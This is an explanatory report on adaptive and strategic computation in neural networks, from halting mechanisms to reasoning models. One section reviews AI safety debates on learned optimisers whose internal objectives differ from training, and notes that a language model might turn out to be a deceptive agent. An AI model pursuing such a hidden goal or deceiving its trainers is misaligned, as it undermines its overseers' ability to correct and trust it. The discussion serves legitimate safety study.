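# Evidence that neural networks learn to allocate their own computation strategically

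## What it means for a network to choose how to use its computation

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical weights set during training. Some networks do the same amount of arithmetic on every input. An ordinary language model runs the same layers for every word it writes, whether the word is "the" or the answer to a sum. Other networks do more arithmetic on some inputs than on others, which researchers call adaptive computation. A network would be using its computation strategically if it did more where the benefit justified it and less where it didn't. An agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, sometimes delays its next useful move, which gives it time to work out a plan. The delay could be a choice or a habit that hard-looking boards trigger, and the two can be difficult to tell apart from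 the agent's behavior alone.

In this report, a network chooses how to use its computation if the amount it uses, or what it uses it for, depends on the benefits and drawbacks of further thinking. Choice in this sense does not imply awareness or intention.

### How a language model spends computation

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it normally predicts only the next token. The numbers the network computes during the pass are called its activations.

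Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out what a single layer does. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. An attention step brings in information from the other tokens the model can see. A small feed-forward network (an "MLP") then works on each token separately. The layer adds both results to the stream:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

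Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) is what attention adds, and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Layer 12 can build on what layer 11 computed, but layer 11 does not run again. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can carry out.

The designer sets the number of layers before training starts, and the network then runs every layer on every token. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, Mohammed (2026) argues that this wastes computation, because a common token in a predictable context gets as much processing as a rare one in an unfamiliar phrase but needs far less.

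Some designs let the amount of computation vary from token to token. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose layers contain pools of sub-networks, or "experts", with a router that picks several for each token. Some experts just return their input, so a token sent to many of these gets less computation. Depending on the token, between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of the model's 560 billion parameters are active. The designers built a controller that adjusts the router to keep the average near 27 billion, but the network learned which tokens get more.

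Even a plain transformer with no such router can vary what it computes and how many tokens it writes. The same layers can track grammar at one token and do arithmetic at another, and in principle they can work on something that matters only several words later. Each token it writes requires another forward pass, and later passes can build on earlier ones. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a thinking language model as one that generates tokens until it emits a special end-of-thinking marker or ends the text. If a model with 40 layers writes 50 tokens before the marker, it runs 2,000 layers in total, and if it writes 500, it runs 20,000. The model's own output determines this total, although every pass has the same depth.

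In prediction training, also called pretraining, the model learns to give high probability to the next token of existing text, and its outputs don't change what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for outcomes, and its own words or actions affect what happens afterwards. If writing out more thinking leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit directly. Most reasoning models, which write out their thinking in a reasoning trace before they answer, are trained this way. It is less clear whether prediction training also favours choices about what to think about, and people disagree about it.

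Researchers have two main tools for studying what happens inside a network, probes and steering. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they train to predict some quantity from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers steer the network by shifting its activations along a chosen direction and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a probe could predict from a model's activations whether more thinking would help, and shifting them along the probe's direction made the model think longer. That would be much better evidence that the model uses this information than the probe alone.

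### The value of computation

Metareasoning is the study of choosing which computations to perform. People worked out what makes such a choice good decades before language models existed. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson and I. J. Good each arrived in 1968 at the idea of choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Good wanted to use it in chess programs.

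*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) uses a medical example to illustrate the choice between acting now and computing further. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant must advise for or against a mechanical ventilator. It can answer immediately from a rough probability of respiratory failure, or keep computing to refine the estimate. A needless ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia, but if she is in respiratory failure, a delay risks cardiac arrest. More computing helps only if the refined probability might cross the threshold at which the advice changes, and it delays treatment she may need. The paper defines the expected value of computation as the gain in expected utility minus the utility lost by computing longer.

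Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the same thinking to board games by treating each step of search as a decision, like a move. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest benefit minus cost until none has a positive net value, then moves. A computation that cannot change which move looks best is worth nothing, however difficult the position. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, written around 1990 but put online much later, refined the method and tested it on Othello. The program won six games and lost two against a standard search six moves deep, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

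Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, take their definition of the value of computation from Russell and Wefald's work of 1991. For a single step it comes to this:

value of one more step = expected utility after the step − expected utility of acting now − cost of the step

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where a step can be more reasoning text, acting now means giving the current answer, and the drawback of another step is the tokens it uses.

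Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each step of thinking subtracts 0.05. If a model would be right 70% of the time by answering now and 78% of the time after one more step, the step is worth taking because the 0.08 gain exceeds the 0.05 penalty. If the step after that would raise accuracy only from 78% to 81%, the model should answer instead, because the 0.03 gain is smaller than the penalty. On a nearly hopeless problem, where a step would raise the chance of success from 10% to 11%, taking the step would lower the expected score by 0.04. A network that weighs the gain against the penalty would answer this problem immediately, whereas one that simply thinks longer when a problem looks hard would think longest on it.

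Changing the reward or the price moves some of these verdicts and leaves others alone:

| Chance of being right, before and after the step | Reward 1, cost 0.05 | Reward 1, cost 0.02 | Reward 2, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 78% | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| 78% to 81% | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10% to 11% | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Lowering the penalty per step or raising the reward makes the step from 78% to 81% worth taking. Another step on the hopeless problem isn't worthwhile in any column, and with a penalty of 0.05, the reward would have to exceed 5 to justify one. These changes leave the problem itself the same, so they are a natural way to find out what a network is responding to.

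A model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor guide to whether it should keep reasoning. Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* that a model can be uncertain because it is close to a better answer, or equally uncertain when more reasoning would not help. Continuing can even replace a correct answer with a wrong one, in which case the extra step has negative value even without counting the compute it uses.

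The one-step formula treats the next step as the last, so it can undervalue a step that achieves little alone but a lot together with later ones. Suppose one step takes a model's accuracy from 70% to 71%, a second takes it to 85%, and the formula deducts 0.05 per step. The first step alone has a net value of -0.04, but the two together gain 0.15 against a deduction of 0.10. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule favours more computing, so does the best possible policy, so the rule errs only by stopping too soon. It often does this, though it works well when each step helps less than the one before. The full definition therefore counts the whole course of thinking that a step opens up. By that definition, a paragraph that seems to achieve little in the middle of a network's reasoning trace isn't necessarily wasted.

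### From fixed allocation to strategic allocation

We can use the formula to sort networks by what determines their use of computation. The lowest level is fixed allocation, where the designer sets the amount of computation and the network cannot change it. The number of layers in an ordinary transformer is an example.

The next level up is difficulty detection, where the network has learned to use more computation on inputs that show signs of being hard, without estimating whether the extra would help. Mohammed's small transformers, which have a learned gate that can mute each layer's contribution to a token, are probably at this level. The gates saved about 55% of the layer operations on a sequence-copying task, but only 22.5% on sorting, which needs comparisons. On Shakespeare, they cut computation more for spaces and punctuation than for letters in the middle of words. In all of these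 cases, extra layers plausibly help more on the harder material, so the results can't show whether the network is responding to difficulty alone or also estimating the benefit of more computation. The models were also tiny, with around five million parameters for the language tasks.

Strategic allocation is the top level, where the use of computation depends on both the value of further thinking and the computation it requires. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates it fairly cleanly from difficulty detection. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. In one version they assigned the points at random, from 1 to 15, so that value was unrelated to difficulty. A strategic model should favour questions that offer many points for few tokens.

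The models mostly answered each exam's questions in the order given. Harder questions got more tokens, but the correlation fell from 0.33 on the shortest exams to 0.11 on the longest. The correlation between tokens and points was 0.00 on the shortest exams and only 0.11 on the longest. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reactive process, in which a model keeps working on a hard question it has already started, without having decided beforehand that the question deserved the effort. That fits difficulty detection well, but it leaves open whether the same models would do better with a single question and a stated price per token, since dividing a budget among competing questions is a separate skill.

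Ni and colleagues built a separate system to decide when a reasoning model should stop. They trained a probe (a small transformer, larger than the usual linear probe) to predict four things from the model's activations: whether answering now would be correct, whether the answer at the natural end would be correct, whether a correct answer would be available at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the eventual one. A small linear rule then uses these predictions to decide whether to stop or continue, with the goal of maximizing correctness minus a penalty for each token. The predictions don't depend on the size of the penalty, so only the linear rule needs refitting when it changes.

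The controller cut token use by an average of 41% in one model and 51% in another across five mathematics benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy. The activations evidently contained information about when to stop, but the models kept writing anyway. Calling this a failure of strategy would be harsh, because a model has no incentive to save tokens if training never penalized it for using them.

Strategic allocation should not require a network to calculate values, even roughly as this controller does, because exact calculation is usually infeasible. Callaway and colleagues describe the full problem of choosing computations optimally as intractable, and Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, note that resources spent on metareasoning are no longer available for solving the problem. People seem to rely on learned shortcuts. For example, a practised exam-taker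 skips a long two-point question without working out its expected return.

Callaway and colleagues tested a shortcut on a simple guessing task, in which their program could buy up to 29 noisy hints before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The program learned how much weight to give a few easily computed estimates of what more information could be worth. It came within about 5% of the best possible policy at every price they tried, and on average it beat the one-step rule by 20%. The program still computed rough values, but a neural network could learn to map features of the situation directly to "stop" or "continue", with no internal quantity that anyone would recognise as a value or a cost.

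Such a shortcut still counts as strategic allocation if it responds correctly to the benefits and penalties of further computation. The network should think less when the penalty for each step rises, think more when a useful step brings a larger reward, and give up early on problems where effort won't help. The last of these may be the most revealing. If more thinking paid off on every hard problem in training, difficulty detection and strategic allocation would have produced the same behaviour on every training example, so training would not have favoured one over the other. Similarly, a network trained with one fixed penalty per step can behave perfectly at that penalty and still be unable to respond when it changes. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml consider when an agent that can stay where it is and deliberate further should do so. A rule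 of waiting at every difficult position would be right only where waiting tends to produce a plan that is worth the delay.

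## The argument that good prediction requires choosing what to think about

An argument from around 2016, before the transformer existed, suggests that training a model to predict could teach it to allocate computation strategically. This seems unlikely, because such training neither penalizes computation nor lets the model choose when to stop. The argument arose in an online debate among AI safety researchers about whether a machine could safely act by predicting what a person would do or approve of. *Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, quotes a version of the claim, which is that whatever predicts a person in a room must use "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". A consequentialist here is anything that chooses actions by their expected results.

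### Choosing thoughts in order to predict

Jessica Taylor gave the fullest version of the argument. People plan partly by using some computations to decide which others are worth doing. In her simplified picture, a person glances at a question, recognises what kind it is, has the thought that this suggests, then uses the result to pick the next thought in the same way. A system that has to predict a competent person's answer to a long mathematics problem could break the problem into parts and solve them. If it chose unhelpful parts, it would work on things with no bearing on the answer, and would predict badly unless it had a huge amount of hardware. A system that predicts the person reliably must therefore choose what to think about at least about as competently as the person does, although its intermediate steps could be quite different.

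The argument depends on the condition about hardware, because it only works where computation is scarce. A system with unlimited computation could pursue every line of thought and would never need to choose.

Taylor's other example is weather forecasting. One neural network chooses which weather simulations to run, and training reinforces each choice according to how much the simulation improved the forecast. Hay and colleagues analysed this kind of metareasoning, and the guessing program of Callaway and colleagues also learned its choices by reinforcement. But the network in Taylor's example takes actions, because a simulation runs only if the network picks it, whereas ordinary prediction training has no step where the network picks an action.

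Paul Christiano had already granted much of this. He thought that something "vaguely consequentialist" guides people through hard problems of all kinds, including when they decide which topics to focus on and which to ignore. He expected that a network that solved such problems would probably contain something similar, and that its builders might not understand how it worked. But he disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about what this meant for safety research. He took Yudkowsky to believe that researchers should concentrate on the new difficulties that future techniques would bring, while he wanted to start with existing techniques, where the problems were concrete. He also complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the possibility of using reinforcement learning to train agents how to think, which is roughly how developers now make reasoning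 models.

Another participant objected that a predictor of people needs no built-in faculty for planning, just as a predictor of weather needs no built-in faculty for weather. Taylor agreed that a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. They disagreed less than it had first seemed, because the objection was to the idea that designers must understand planning before they can build a good predictor. That objection is compatible with the idea that a good enough predictor will plan.

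### Which predictions need it

Nobody in the exchange could say at what point prediction starts to require choosing what to think about. Christiano passed on a suggestion that a network can learn directly anything a person can do in about 100 milliseconds. Taylor thought her argument was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks but much less clear for one who thinks for a minute, where shallow pattern recognition might be enough. She expected primitive planning to predict weather or physics decently, but not a person doing new research for more than an hour.

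The argument is harder to apply to text. A proof that took two weeks to find may fill a single page, and the model is given each line before it has to predict the next, so it never has to reproduce the two weeks of work. Most of its score also depends on other things. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 1,000-token solution depend on the key insight, and that finding the insight would cut the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) by 2 on each of them. The average loss would fall by only 0.02. That incentive may matter with enough training, but improvements in grammar, topic and style will usually reduce the loss more until the model has exhausted them.

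*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues for the stronger claim that the model which best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are general in a way that collections of heuristics are not. A commenter replied that this imagines an advanced agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas developers actually make predictors by fitting a model to past observations. The reply persuades me that the boxed agent is the wrong picture, but fitting searches for whatever predicts well, so it could still find a model that chooses what to think about.

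### What a fixed text can and cannot reward

For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, prediction training minimises the sum

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + …, where ℓₜ = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Each term is small when the model gave the true next token a high probability. The length of the text fixes the number of terms, each term comes from one forward pass, and no term measures computation.

A model therefore cannot gain time during training by writing out intermediate steps. Consider the training text "17 × 24 = 408", where 408 is one token. A model that gives 408 a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token. Suppose another model would do better by writing out the multiplication first, so it puts most of its probability on the start of an explanation and only 5% on 408. Its loss is 3.00, and the next token it receives is 408 regardless of its prediction, so training pushes it to predict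 the answer immediately.

When the author wrote out the working, the model learns to write it out too, at about the same length. People tend to write more when a problem is harder, so a model could learn a sensible-looking relation between difficulty and length purely by imitation.

The model also cannot make its task easier by steering the text. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* shows this with a toy model that predicts one item and then another. To put numbers on this, suppose the first item is 0 half the time, in which case the second is certain, and otherwise the second is equally likely to be any of eight values. The average loss on the second item is at best 1.04. If the model gives an initial 0 a probability of 90% instead of 50%, its average loss on the first item rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Its loss on the second item does not fall, because training supplies the true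 first item whatever the model predicted.

Activations are different. Later tokens can read them through attention, so a change in what the model computes at one token can change its loss on many others. If h is an activation at token i, the training signal it receives is

∂L/∂h = ∂ℓᵢ/∂h + the sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂h over all later tokens j

The first part rewards help with the next prediction, and the second rewards pre-caching, which means computing something now that helps only later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third way a computation can arise. The network uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that training strengthens because it helps at one position will also appear at others, including some where it is useless. Information about the future in an activation may therefore be a by-product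 that training never rewarded at that position.

In one of their toy tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. To do well, a model has to record at each early token whether the previous token was "A", even though this doesn't help it predict the next token, which is random. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the second part of the signal, which runs from later losses to earlier activations, their two-layer models could not learn the task.

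A network can do only a limited amount of computation in a forward pass, so doing one computation can mean forgoing another, even though the loss doesn't penalize computation itself. Suppose that at some easy token a network has room for one of two computations. The first would cut the loss on the next token by 0.01. The second would retrieve a fact that cuts the loss on a later token by 0.30, but only if the text goes on to use the fact. If that happens one time in ten, retrieval cuts the loss by 0.03 on average and is the better choice. If it happens only one time in fifty, the average reduction is 0.006, so the first computation is better. A network that could judge from the context which case it was in, and choose accordingly, would be allocating its computation strategically and would have a lower loss than one that always made the same choice.

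*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) and other papers have tried to measure how much capacity models devote to later tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* suggests that a model facing a hard problem later in a text will work on it "in the back of its head" during the tokens in between. Those tokens add room for parallel work, but they don't allow a longer chain of reasoning. A layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so in a 40-layer model no chain of internal steps exceeds 40 layers, however many tokens intervene. A result can return to the bottom of the stack only through a written token, and in training the text is already written, so the model can't pass its own results back this way.

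Training can also fail to find a good plan that it would in principle reward. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers a task where a model must produce two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then name two of its children. But during training the model is given the true first sibling when it predicts the second, so it can learn which siblings go together without choosing a parent, which is an easier way to reduce its loss at each token. With n children per parent, learning the pairs this way takes about n times as much data as the natural method.

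### In what sense a predictor is short-sighted

Researchers often call prediction training myopic, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of the term. A model is cognitively myopic if its computation doesn't take the future into account. Prediction training discourages this, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. A model has value myopia, or prediction myopia, if it optimizes only for its next prediction. The transformer's training signal discourages this too, because it rewards activations for their effect on the whole sequence. A model is consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its outputs on the world. Prediction training does favour consequence-blindness, because the model's outputs don't affect the text it is scored against.

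Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, based his case for optimism on the last of these. He prefers to call the usual training "postdictive" because the answer already exists when the model guesses it. He argues that training encourages a behaviour if doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. Better ways of processing data meet this condition, and he accepts that a predictor may search through several strategies for making a prediction and use the most promising one, which is very close to what Taylor described. Training doesn't encourage a model to take account of effects outside the algorithm, because a model that begins to do so predicts a fixed text no better than before.

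He adds that if a network happened on a pattern of memory access that corrupted the computer's record of its loss, backpropagation, the method that computes the training signal, would have no tendency to refine that pattern. Backpropagation differentiates the intended calculation, which doesn't include the hardware fault. A method that tried random changes and kept whatever lowered the recorded loss would refine the pattern.

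Byrnes claimed that training would produce only this inward-looking kind of processing, but he called the claim a low-confidence hunch. It is still a good answer to anyone who infers directly from "the model chooses its thoughts" that "the model will try to influence the world". It doesn't count against strategic allocation itself, which can happen entirely inside the algorithm.

### When the model writes its own reasoning

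The limits above come from the fixed text, and reinforcement learning on written reasoning removes it. The model writes a trace and an answer, and training maximises something like

J = average reward for the answer − λ × average number of tokens written

where the averages are over text that the model itself produces, and λ is the price per token, which may be zero. Writing out 17 × 24 in stages, which raised the loss on the fixed text, raises the reward if it leads to 408 more often.

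| Choice | Prediction training on fixed text | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What to compute within a forward pass | Rewarded if it lowers the loss | Rewarded if it improves the outcome |
| Preparing information for later tokens | Rewarded if later predictions use it | Rewarded if later steps use it |
| Writing a token because it makes later steps easier | Not rewarded | Rewarded |
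| Writing more before the answer | Not rewarded, though the model can imitate authors who did | Rewarded if it improves the answer enough |
| Stopping early to save computation | Not rewarded | Rewarded if tokens have a price or a limit |

Training rewards a model for following the value-of-computation rule when λ is positive. If λ is zero, reinforcement learning can still teach the model which thoughts help, but it does little to train it to stop working on a problem it can't solve.

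Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) note in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model trained only to predict can also gain computation by reasoning in writing if someone prompts it to. If the model is still just a predictor, however, each step is its guess at what some reasoner would write next, and how much it thinks depends on which reasoner it is predicting.

The two kinds of training overlap somewhat. Developers can have a model write many traces, keep the ones that reached correct answers, and run ordinary prediction training on those. The loss is unchanged, but the selection rewards traces for their results. Text by earlier models in the training data could have a similar but weaker effect, if people mostly publish the outputs that worked.

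### Why an internal planner worries safety researchers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. Sometimes the network it finds is also an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Training selects that network for good performance, but nobody writes its internal objective, so that objective can differ from the one used in training.

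"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would perform equally well in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would competently navigate to the furniture. The paper calls the problem of making the internal objective match the training objective inner alignment.

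Taylor raised a version of this worry about predictors. A system might be very good at planning towards objectives but mediocre at working out which objective a person has. It would predict people's plans well enough in training, but then occasionally produce a capable plan for the wrong goal.

Byrnes argued that an imperfect internal criterion in a predictor would mostly cause bad predictions, which further training would correct. Evan Hubinger replied that training can produce a planner with goals other than prediction, even if it never rewards those goals, because such a planner might be the simplest system that predicts well. Byrnes doubted this, since a model that can't plan in the real world at all should be simpler still and would predict just as well. Their disagreement depends on whether planning about the world is a separate ability or follows more or less automatically from the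 ability to model the world and search over strategies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* partly supports the optimistic view. It calls prediction the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, because the objective is so simple, but it still lists a deceptive agent among the things a language model might turn out to be.

A network that chooses its computations by a learned shortcut isn't an optimiser in this sense, because the shortcut involves no search and no represented objective. Inner alignment is a greater worry for a network that compares possible lines of thought while it runs, because it needs an internal standard for choosing between them, and that standard may differ from the one its trainers intended.

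## Networks trained to decide when to stop computing

Prediction training on fixed text doesn't penalize computation, and an ordinary transformer has no way to stop early. A designer can add a component that ends the computation and a loss term that grows with each step. Researchers have trained networks like this since at least 2016. These networks are the easiest place to look for strategic allocation, because their training rewards stopping when further steps would reduce the prediction loss by less than they add to the penalty.

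### The first stopping mechanisms

Graves introduced the best-known early design in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and normally updates its internal state once per item. Graves let it repeat the update before moving to the next item. After each update, an added halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers total at least 1 − ε. The small constant ε (0.01 in the experiments) lets the network stop after a single update, since the unit's output never quite reaches 1.

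Suppose the unit emits 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running sums are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after three steps. The first two steps get weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the last gets the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network's output is the average of its three intermediate outputs with these weights. Its ponder cost is the number of steps plus the remainder, or 3.2, and training minimises

prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

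where τ is a price that the designer picks by hand.

The ponder cost includes the remainder because the step count, which changes in jumps, provides no useful gradient for training. If the first two outputs rise to 0.4 and 0.58, the count is still three, but the remainder falls to 0.02 and the ponder cost to 3.02. Once they reach 0.4 and 0.6, the network stops after two steps and the ponder cost drops to 2.6.

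Penalizing the average stopping time, which seems more natural, failed to limit computation because networks learned to put almost all the weight on the first step and then keep computing. With a weight of 0.98 on step 1 and 0.02 on step 20, the average is only 1.38 steps, although the network has run 20. The final step could still determine the answer because the network made its values at that step large enough to outweigh the others.

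One of Graves's tests was parity, where the network must say whether a string of up to 64 bits contains an odd number of ones. Without the stopping mechanism, the network got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With the time penalty τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of bits. The number of steps tracked difficulty less closely on chains of logic gates, where some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest case in the set. The results also depended heavily on τ.

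Dehghani and colleagues brought the idea to transformers in 2019 with the Universal Transformer, which applies one shared block of layers repeatedly and can learn when to halt. In 2021 Banino, Balaguer and Blundell published PonderNet, which they designed to be more stable to train. At each step, the network outputs the probability of stopping there, given that it has not already stopped. If the first two outputs are 0.3 and 0.5 and the third step is the last one allowed, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.3, at step 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at step 3 with the remaining 0.35.

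PonderNet scores the prediction at every step separately and averages the losses, not the outputs. If the losses at the three steps are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 1.09. A network can no longer hide its real work in a step with little weight, because a bad prediction at a likely stopping point raises the loss directly. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, write objectives of this kind as

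L = Σ q(t) ℓ(t) + β KL(q ‖ π)

Here q(t) is the probability of stopping at step t, ℓ(t) is the loss at that step, and π is a distribution over stopping times that the designer chose in advance. The KL term measures how far q differs from π and is zero when they match. PonderNet's π is geometric, so the probability of stopping at a given step under π falls by a constant factor from each step to the next.

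### A test on problems of known difficulty

Nobody knows how much computation each token in ordinary text requires, so a good benchmark score doesn't show that a network gave its extra steps to the right tokens. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers, of 5 to 14 million parameters, on problems whose difficulty they could set. Their design, ANIRA, processes each token with an opening layer, a shared block that can repeat up to a maximum number of times, and a closing layer that makes the prediction. When the block stops repeating for a token, that token's activations are frozen but remain available for processing the other tokens.

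ANIRA has two variants. The early decider predicts, before the first repetition, how many repetitions to run for each token. The stepwise decider outputs a stopping probability after each repetition and stops when the accumulated probability reaches one half. Moosa and colleagues kept both deciders small, at about 8% of the parameters, because a large early decider could make its prediction by carrying out the whole computation itself.

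Both variants minimise the same objective:

L = prediction loss + γ × average over tokens of KL(q ‖ p), with p(d) proportional to b^(−d)

where d is the number of repetitions, or depth. For this choice of p, the penalty on one token works out as

KL(q ‖ p) = (log b) × expected depth − entropy of q + a constant

Each extra repetition carries a penalty of γ log b, and the entropy term slightly rewards spreading probability over several depths. On one task, γ was 0.1 and b was 2, so the penalty was about 0.07.

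This objective is closely related to the value of computation. Take one token by itself, leaving aside its effect on other tokens and how the two terms are averaged over a sequence. If stopping at depth d gives a loss of ℓ(d), the best possible stopping distribution is

q(d) proportional to b^(−d) × exp(−ℓ(d)/γ)

With the values above, the odds of running one more repetition rather than stopping are ½ × exp(gain/0.1), where the gain is the fall in loss from that repetition. The odds of continuing are 3.7 to 1 for a gain of 0.2 and 0.6 to 1 for a gain of 0.02, and they are even when the gain equals the penalty of 0.07. A network that minimised the objective perfectly would therefore follow the value-of-computation rule, with some randomness near the threshold. But it would have to estimate the gain from its activations, and it might instead learn to use a cruder signal that usually correlates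 with the gain.

The tasks were these:

- In modular arithmetic, the network evaluates an expression in which operators come before their operands, with all results taken modulo 23. "× + 3 4 5" means (3 + 4) × 5 = 35, which leaves 12. Difficulty is the number of operators, from 3 to 16 in training.
- In the graph task, the network reads a list of dependencies between 3 to 30 items and must list everything that one of them depends on, directly or indirectly, in a fixed order. Difficulty is the number of items.
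- A benchmark of textbook algorithms, such as sorting and string matching, varies the size of the input.
- An artificial grammar has no single setting for difficulty, so Moosa and colleagues ran a parser on the text and recorded how much work it did at each token.

The networks were trained without any signal of difficulty, yet they used more depth on harder inputs in all of these tasks. On the two tasks trained separately, accuracy was 94.3% for arithmetic and 100% for graphs, and the stepwise decider needed fewer repetitions than the early one. On the grammar, the rank correlation between a token's expected depth and the number of ways the parser could continue was 0.67 for the early decider and 0.46 for the stepwise one. Because b was 1 for the grammar, training didn't penalise repetitions, so this correlation can't come from saving computation. It presumably reflects where extra depth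 improved the prediction.

Early in training, the networks quickly increased their depth, often almost to the maximum, and learned the easier problems before the harder ones. Later they reduced their depth while keeping their accuracy. The training objective should produce this pattern. While a network still gets many answers wrong, extra steps can reduce the loss by much more than the penalty for using them. Once accuracy is high, the loss can be reduced further mainly by removing unnecessary steps. However, training balanced accuracy against depth over many thousands of weight updates, so the trained network doesn't necessarily do so itself when it solves a problem.

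The arithmetic task produced a more surprising result. The prediction loss covered only the answer, but the compute penalty covered every token, so any repetition spent on the question was pure expense unless it helped with the answer later. The early decider still spent heavily at particular points in the question. When an operator began the second operand of a larger operation, its depth was about

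4.1 + 0.63 × (operators in the part just completed) + 0.26 × (number of operations still open)

The network used about 7 repetitions after a completed part with four operators inside two open operations, compared with between 1.5 and 2.7 for plain numbers. It seems to have worked out each part of the expression as soon as it had read it. This is pre-caching, and it is good evidence that training can teach a network to do computation that helps only later, even when computation is penalized.

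### What the two deciders respond to

To find out what drove depth on the graph task, Moosa and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the depth of each answer token, using four features and controlling for the size of the graph. The correct procedure for this task is a depth-first search, which follows one chain of dependencies to its end before turning to the next. The first feature describes the graph itself and counts the other items in the answer that depend directly on the item the network is writing. The other three describe the state of the search at that item: how far into a chain it is, how many items are ready to be written, and how many become ready because of this one. The table gives each feature's coefficient and the additional share of the variation in depth that it explains.

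| Feature | Early decider | Stepwise decider |
|---|---|---|
| Items that depend on this one | +0.134 (3.5%) | +0.168 (2.9%) |
| Depth of the search | −0.005 (under 0.5%) | +0.302 (5.1%) |
| Items ready to be written | +0.047 (0.6%) | +0.171 (3.6%) |
| Items that this one makes ready | −0.079 (0.5%) | −0.286 (3.7%) |

One more level of search depth is associated with about 0.3 more repetitions in the stepwise decider and practically none in the early one. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early decider relies on the surface structure of the graph and the stepwise decider on the progress of the algorithm. Their conclusion about the stepwise decider is well supported. Their conclusion about the early decider needs some care, because the coefficient for surface structure is larger in the stepwise decider. The early decider differs in that it responds to little besides surface structure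 and the size of the graph. In a version of the regression that treated size as an ordinary number, size added 28% for the early decider and under 5% for the stepwise one.

Some of this contrast is built into the design, because the early decider sees a token after only one layer, which may not be enough to work out how far a search has got. The three search features also measure progress only through the network's list of answers, and they don't change while it repeats its block on a single token. A token with many items ready to be written may just be harder, because there are more candidates to choose between. So the regression shows that the stepwise decider responds to a finer and more relevant kind of difficulty, but not that it stops because it has detected that the work is finished.

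### Where more steps stop helping

On input sizes not used in training, both variants still used more repetitions for larger inputs on the textbook algorithms, but their accuracy fell sharply, even at sizes between two training sizes. On arithmetic, accuracy collapsed beyond 16 operators. The stopping mechanism can't be the cause, since accuracy also collapsed for a repeating network with fixed depth and an ordinary transformer, and the stepwise decider did slightly better than the rest.

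In training, larger inputs had always benefited from more steps, so only sizes not seen in training can show whether the networks respond to size itself or estimate how much another step would help. On those sizes, the number of steps still followed input size, which is some evidence against the idea that the networks estimate the benefit. It isn't conclusive, because a network that did estimate the benefit could also be wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in training had taught these networks to recognize a problem they couldn't solve.

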